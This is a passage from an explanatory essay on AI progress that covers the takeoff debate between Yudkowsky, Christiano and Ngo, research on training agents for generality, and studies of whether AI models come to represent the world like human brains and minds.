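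He also denied that small improvements in a design lead to small improvements in results. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's technology, but they haven't got 10% of the way to the Moon. A nuclear chain reaction dies down if each neutron leads to 0.999 others on average, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. In his view, Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then explains away the clearest example against it.

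Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the premises in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. They may lack culture because it isn't much use until an animal is already clever. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, the expected number of attempts before the first failure is

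1 / (1 − f)

This is 10 if f is 90% and 20 if f is 95%. That small improvement in copying doubles how long a skill lasts, so culture could suddenly become worthwhile without any change in what selection favoured.

Ngo illustrated the disagreement with a thought experiment in which somebody bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seemed closest to building a technological civilization. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be just as abrupt.

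He also doubted the fourth premise, giving a 30% chance that people would keep finding every simple but powerful improvement. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type in 1969. Developers may also be unable to specify the ability they want, so they train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the training generalizes.

Progress since then has mostly followed the path Christiano expected. METR's time horizon has grown from seconds to about a day through many intermediate models, and AI was useful to millions of people long before it could do most jobs. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet seen anything between the shallow generality of systems like GPT-3 and human generality, but the models of 2026 seem to fall between the two.

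Reasoning models provide a more specific test, because they came from a fairly simple idea that developers applied only after building very large models. Ngo had warned that a late insight could cause a bigger jump because there would be more computing power to exploit it. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but there was no single leap like the one from chimpanzees to people.

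Yudkowsky was right that steady improvement can have abrupt results. Within months, AI went from solving almost no famous open problems in mathematics to solving dozens. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth close to its usual rate, and world output is growing by far less than 19% a year. Neither side has been proven right about the events they disagreed on most, in which AI far surpasses people and rapidly improves itself, because those events haven't happened.

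Ngo's doubt about measurement has proved the most useful for judging whether AI will have a human-like profile of abilities. Developers select for what they can measure rather than for general usefulness, and models are strongest in the areas that are measured. An uneven model can also succeed commercially because people do the parts of a job that it can't, whereas an animal has to manage its whole life without such help.

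### Training for generality directly

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes two routes to general AI. On the task-based route, developers train a system separately for each job. On the generalization-based route, they train it on other things until it has broad cognitive skills that it can apply to jobs it has barely practised. Humans took the second route, using skills that evolved for other purposes to do modern jobs such as running a company. Ngo argues that AI may need it too for work such as a chief executive's, where there are few examples to learn from and decisions take years to show results.

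DeepMind tried the second route in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment. Software generated the landscapes and the goals, such as holding a purple ball or keeping an opponent from seeing you. It also adjusted the tasks during training so they were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents. The last generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent took 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks.

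The agents earned at least some reward on nearly all the test tasks they hadn't trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they lacked a solution, they often moved objects around until something worked. With 30 minutes of extra training, they also learned some hard games that agents trained from scratch couldn't learn at all.

In 2023, DeepMind introduced AdA, an agent designed to adapt to new tasks without changing its parameters. In its version of XLand, hidden rules determined what happened when two objects touched. For instance, both might vanish and leave a new object behind. AdA remembered its earlier attempts at each task, and it learned to experiment early and use the results in later attempts. On new hand-designed tasks, it adapted within minutes, about as quickly as human players. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than those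 trained on a pool of 200 million.

These agents could do nothing outside their playground. Karpathy told Patel that the field's earlier work on games, including his own project at OpenAI, had tried to build complete agents too soon. A network that tries random actions almost never earns a reward in a complicated world, so it needs good representations first, which pretraining provides. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees that the order matters and adds that abilities tend to come quickly once the groundwork exists.

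More recent systems follow that order. DeepMind's SIMA 2 (November 2025), an agent built on the Gemini language model, plays three-dimensional video games. It roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and could follow instructions in games it hadn't trained on. It also practised without human demonstrations, using Gemini to set tasks and score its attempts. DeepMind tried it in worlds that another model, Genie 3, had generated from a short description, so such agents may no longer depend on game designers for places to practise. But SIMA 2 still struggled with long tasks and remembered only its recent actions. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose models could do part of what AdA had done, without being confined to one simulated environment.

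### Coverage or generality

Training on many environments doesn't necessarily produce generality, because of what the training rewards. With n environments, it raises

average reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

where R₁ is the reward in the first environment, and so on. A system that has stored a separate solution for every environment can score just as well as one that explores, works out the rules and plans. Only their performance in new environments tells them apart.

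When an agent trains in only a few environments, memorizing solutions is often easier than learning a general skill. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2018 with CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and agents trained on 16,000 still did worse.

In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on simple prediction problems in which each task had its own hidden rule. With few training tasks, the networks behaved as if every new problem had to follow one of the rules they had learned in training. Above a certain number of tasks, they learned to infer new rules from the examples they were given.

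Something similar may explain why evolution produced so few flexible learners. Patel relays Gwern Branwen's suggestion that only a narrow range of problems favours learning. Selection can build a solution into the genes if the problem stays the same for long enough, and it doesn't act on problems that matter too little. A larger brain is a net advantage only when important problems keep changing.

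By this standard, the best training environments are those whose solutions aren't worth storing. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model gives some evidence on whether this works for language models. The company generated more than 1,800 artificial environments with tasks that were hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip within a budget. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved the model's scores on separate tests of software tool use, while training only on programming and web search did not. The gain therefore came from training on a wider variety of tasks, though the tests were fairly similar to the artificial environments.

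So training on many environments can produce generality, but only within a family of related tasks. Raventós's networks could learn any rule of the mathematical type they were trained on and nothing else, and AdA could learn any game in its playground. Claude Opus 5 may have had the same limitation, since it improved much less on Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Frontier models train on a far larger family, which includes most of what people have written. But nearly all of their practice tasks end within hours or days and have results that software can score. Learning a trade or raising a child takes years and has no such score, so success in the training environments is only weak evidence that a model could do either.

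## Whether better models come to work like human minds

Dealing with the same world might be enough to make people and AI models work alike, even though training and evolution are very different. Performance can't show whether they do, because ravens and apes solve similar problems with differently built brains. Researchers have to look inside the systems, or study mistakes and habits that reveal how a system reached its answer.

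### How to compare two systems from the inside

When a neural network processes a picture or a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its representation of that item. A brain scan of somebody looking at the same picture gives another list. We can compare the network with the brain by checking whether pairs of items that have similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other. We can't compare the lists number by number, because they differ in length and the third number in one doesn't correspond to the third in the other.

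Take three invented models and three items, a wolf, a dog and a bus:

| | Wolf | Dog | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Model B | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Model C | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1) |

Multiplying two items' matching numbers and adding up the results gives their similarity within a model. For the wolf and the dog in model A, this is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

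| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Dog and bus | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Wolf and bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B both put the dog nearest to the wolf, though A uses two numbers per item and B uses three. Model C puts the dog nearest to the bus, as a system might if it sorted things by whether they are found in towns.

One way to score the match is to correlate the columns of the second table, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. A and B correlate almost perfectly, and A and C at 0.54. Another way is to find each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and calculate

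score = average share of the k neighbours that both models have in common

With k = 1, A and B score 1. A and C score 0.67 because they agree on the nearest neighbour for the wolf and the bus but not for the dog. Two unrelated models would average k / (n − 1) for n items, or 0.5 here, so 0.67 is a poor score.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall. Pictures and text are the shadows, and the researchers argue roughly as follows:

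1. Pictures, text and other data all come from the same world.
2. Few ways of representing that world are good enough for many tasks at once.
3. Larger models are better at finding those few, and training favours the simplest of them.
4. So capable models come to represent the world alike, whatever data they learned from.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If each new task ruled out half of the remaining representations, only about one in a thousand would be left after ten tasks.

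Huh and colleagues also showed mathematically what the shared representation could be in an idealized world. There, some kinds of training make the similarity of two things equal, apart from a constant, to

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If forks and plates each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, the ratio is 5. Counting them in photographs would give the same ratio as counting them in sentences if the sentences mentioned everything the photographs showed, but real captions never do. Huh and colleagues also point out that a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", so models that receive different information can't converge completely.

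Part of their evidence was that, among 78 vision models, those that could solve more kinds of visual task had representations more similar to one another. They then gave 1,024 captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the other items that a model represented most similarly. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But even the best-matched pair of models shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average, a score of about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

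The argument is about AI models, and extending it to people also requires assuming that brains face much the same tasks. That is plausible for recognizing objects but less so for human life as a whole, since no language model has to feed a body or keep it upright.

### What the retests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. First, when a model uses many numbers to represent each item and the test has few items, unrelated representations partly match by chance. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, so one pair is likely to match well by chance.

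To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. This gives a threshold that chance alone rarely exceeds, and

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with negative values counted as zero. An impressive 0.5 shrinks to 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4. On one measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. On the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, like models A and B in the example.

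*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each model into a single network, using the shortest possible links, and compared which items were linked in different models. More capable models agreed more on these links too. The agreement was weaker when the links also had to match in length.

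A more damaging result came from adding pictures. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so two models can match for lack of alternatives. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the match between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbour for every 12 items. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Both matches are sensible, but they reflect different ways of organizing cars.

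Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that the match with vision no longer rose with scores on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. When they used careful picture descriptions instead, general knowledge correlated at 0.66 with the match with vision across 21 language models. The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on school arithmetic showed no significant correlation, which suggests that the models share knowledge of things rather than skill at reasoning.

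Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pictures at a time, so they didn't test the fine detail where Koepke and colleagues found disagreement. The two results are compatible. Better language models divide the world into roughly the same categories as vision models, but organize the items within them differently.

### Likeness to brains

To compare a model with a brain, researchers usually show both the same pictures and look for a weighted sum of the model's internal values that predicts the activity at each point in the brain. They fit the weights on some pictures and test the predictions on others. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognizing objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. For some years, it seemed that better vision models would automatically be better models of the brain.

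The relationship then reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 vision models with recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps them recognize objects. The more accurate models predicted the neurons' activity less well. A later review, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Models at that point explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity. EVA-02, a 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

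A controlled experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled pictures, and compared them with people's brain scans. Larger versions matched the brain only slightly better. The average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose from 0.096 to 0.107 as the number of parameters grew about fiftyfold. During training, the models came to resemble the brain's early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex much later. The areas they matched last were those that grow most between infancy and adulthood.

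Even this small gain may depend on the choice of data. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) reports that the largest DINOv3 scores 0.12 for its match with human visual cortex, while the base version scores 0.13 and EfficientNets, an older family of networks, score up to 0.19.

A high score may also show only that a model contains enough information to predict a brain area's activity, not that it is organized like that area. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. The best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. But models with very different designs scored about the same, so the researchers added a stricter test of whether the models reproduced each visual area's characteristic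 pattern of similarity to all the other areas, which is stable from person to person. Every model reproduced this pattern less well than another person's brain did, and the V-JEPA models, which had the highest ordinary scores, did badly in most areas.

Language models stop becoming more brain-like at a fairly small size. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters predict brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion do clearly worse. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) finds no systematic gain between about 7 and 14 billion parameters, using scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Even when larger models do match human data better, the gain doesn't always come from what they learned. *The Depth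 of a Prediction* (2026) cites a study that used models' internal numbers to predict how long people take to read each word. The larger models did better largely because they supplied more numbers to fit, and untrained networks of the same size achieved much of the same fit.

These studies all needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they used openly available models far smaller than Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. They can't rule out that similarity starts to rise again at larger scale, but nothing in them suggests it will.

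### Mistakes and the reasons behind them

Two systems that are nearly always right will agree most of the time however they work. If each names 90% of pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A fair measure of shared mistakes therefore counts only the agreement beyond this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

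If the two systems agree on 91% of pictures, the consistency is 0.5. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this measure on vision networks in 2020. The networks made much the same mistakes as each other, but their mistakes matched people's only slightly more often than they would by chance.

Linsley, Feng and Serre report that networks' mistakes have since become more human as accuracy has improved. But the parts of a picture that networks rely on have become less like the parts people rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture that they thought showed what the object was. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The most human-like network captured about half of the variation in people's marks, and more accurate networks captured much less. Some of these relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

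### Reading a sentence

Readers slow down at words they don't expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is a language model's loss on that single word, in bits. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Researchers can test whether a model's surprisals predict how long people spend reading each word.

As language models improved, they predicted human reading times better at first and then worse. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that the fit declined steadily with size in 13 models from two families. Larger models particularly underestimated how long people spend on names. Suppose a small model gives an obscure surname a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 12 bits of surprisal, while a large model has seen it often enough to give it 1 in 16, or 4 bits.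 If the reader has never met the name, the small model better predicts how long they will spend on it. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler found that most models fitted best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what current models receive.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites work in which the decline persisted after researchers removed the test passages from the training text, so earlier exposure to those passages can't fully explain it. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) proposes that reading speed depends on simple statistics about which words tend to follow each other, while large models learn far more complicated ones. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025)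 reports a similar decline in how well models predict brain scans.

However, all these studies used a model's final prediction. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) instead takes word probabilities from earlier layers, and finds that those from large models fit human data as well as those from small models, or better. The timing also roughly matches. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes results in which shallow layers best predicted fast measures, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, and deeper layers predicted slower brain responses. So a large model may pass through a human-like stage before reaching a prediction that no person would make. The comparison somewhat favours large models, though, because they give researchers more layers to pick the best from.

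### Centaur

If capable models don't become human-like by themselves, developers can train them to. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, including gambling and memory tasks, along with more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 participants. They then trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict each choice.

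Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also did well on some tasks outside its training data. Its internal representations moved closer to human brain activity, although nobody had trained it on brain scans. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a practical use for Centaur, in which researchers refine a simple, understandable model of a task until it predicts almost as well as Centaur does.

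Critics deny that any of this shows human-like thinking. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that when Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur, its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but O'Grady (2025) mentions that Centaur recalled far more than any person could. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, but apparently it didn't acquire the limits that produce them.

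*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises another possibility, that a model could predict many choices by learning people's habits, without understanding the task. In repetitive experiments, people fall into habits such as staying with an option they have just picked. In a study that Yan summarizes for Neuroscience News, Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur's answers depend on its instructions. They changed the instructions so that following them would lead to different answers. A person would have noticed the change, but Centaur often continued to give answers that fitted the original experiment.

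The dispute is partly philosophical. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching outputs show human-likeness only if we assume functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. But even a functionalist could reject Centaur, because minds also forget digits and follow new instructions. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Pirolli and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains that a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Predicting familiar kinds of choice is a weak test by this standard, since a model that relied on habits would also pass. The memory and instruction tests were able to reveal differences between Centaur and people, and both found them.

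### Three causes of likeness

Models could come to resemble people because both learn about the same world, because models learn from human text, or because developers deliberately tune them to resemble people. Only the first would be convergence in the sense of the Platonic hypothesis. All three apply to frontier models, so researchers can't tell from a model's likeness to people which one was responsible. To find out, they need to compare models that differ in only one respect.

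| Comparison | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same vision model before and after training (Raugel and colleagues) | Match with the brain rises from 0.03 to 0.09 | Learning, as opposed to the network's design |
| Copies trained on everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells (Raugel and colleagues) | All become more brain-like, everyday photographs most | A shared world, without text |
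| Llama before and after training on human choices (Centaur) | Predicts choices better and moves closer to brain activity | Deliberate tuning |
| Vision networks with and without training on the ClickMe marks (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues) | Predicts monkeys' neurons better | Deliberate tuning |

The second row is the best evidence that a shared world has some effect. A network trained only on microscope images of cells still became somewhat more like a human brain, probably because edges and textures follow similar statistics everywhere. Training on everyday photographs increased the similarity more, but those photographs also reflect human choices about what to photograph and how to frame it. In a second example, Huh and colleagues worked out similarities between colours from how often the colours occur near each other in photographs, and got roughly the arrangement that people perceive.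 Language models trained only on text produced a similar arrangement.

The ClickMe result shows that vision models don't have to become less like the visual cortex as they become more accurate. When training rewarded the same kinds of network for relying on the parts of an image that people rely on, they became more like the visual cortex without losing accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, and accurate networks learn other features that work just as well.

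The effect of human text is the hardest to isolate because people wrote nearly all text. One possible experiment would train two copies of a model on the same events, one from people's descriptions and the other from automatic records, such as positions, times and temperatures. If both became equally human-like, learning about the same world would be enough to explain the likeness. If only the first did, the likeness would come from how people divide up and describe events. The differences Koepke and colleagues found between text and image models suggest that descriptions do add structure of their own.

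Researchers can also make a model less brain-like and test what else it loses. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained to match brain activity less well. In one test, the match dropped significantly for six participants, while the model's ability to predict words didn't change significantly. Good word prediction therefore doesn't require the most brain-like representation available. This counts against the second premise of the Platonic argument, at least for a single task. The premise says that alternative representations run out as the number of tasks grows, so the same experiment on a model with a much wider range of abilities would test it more directly.
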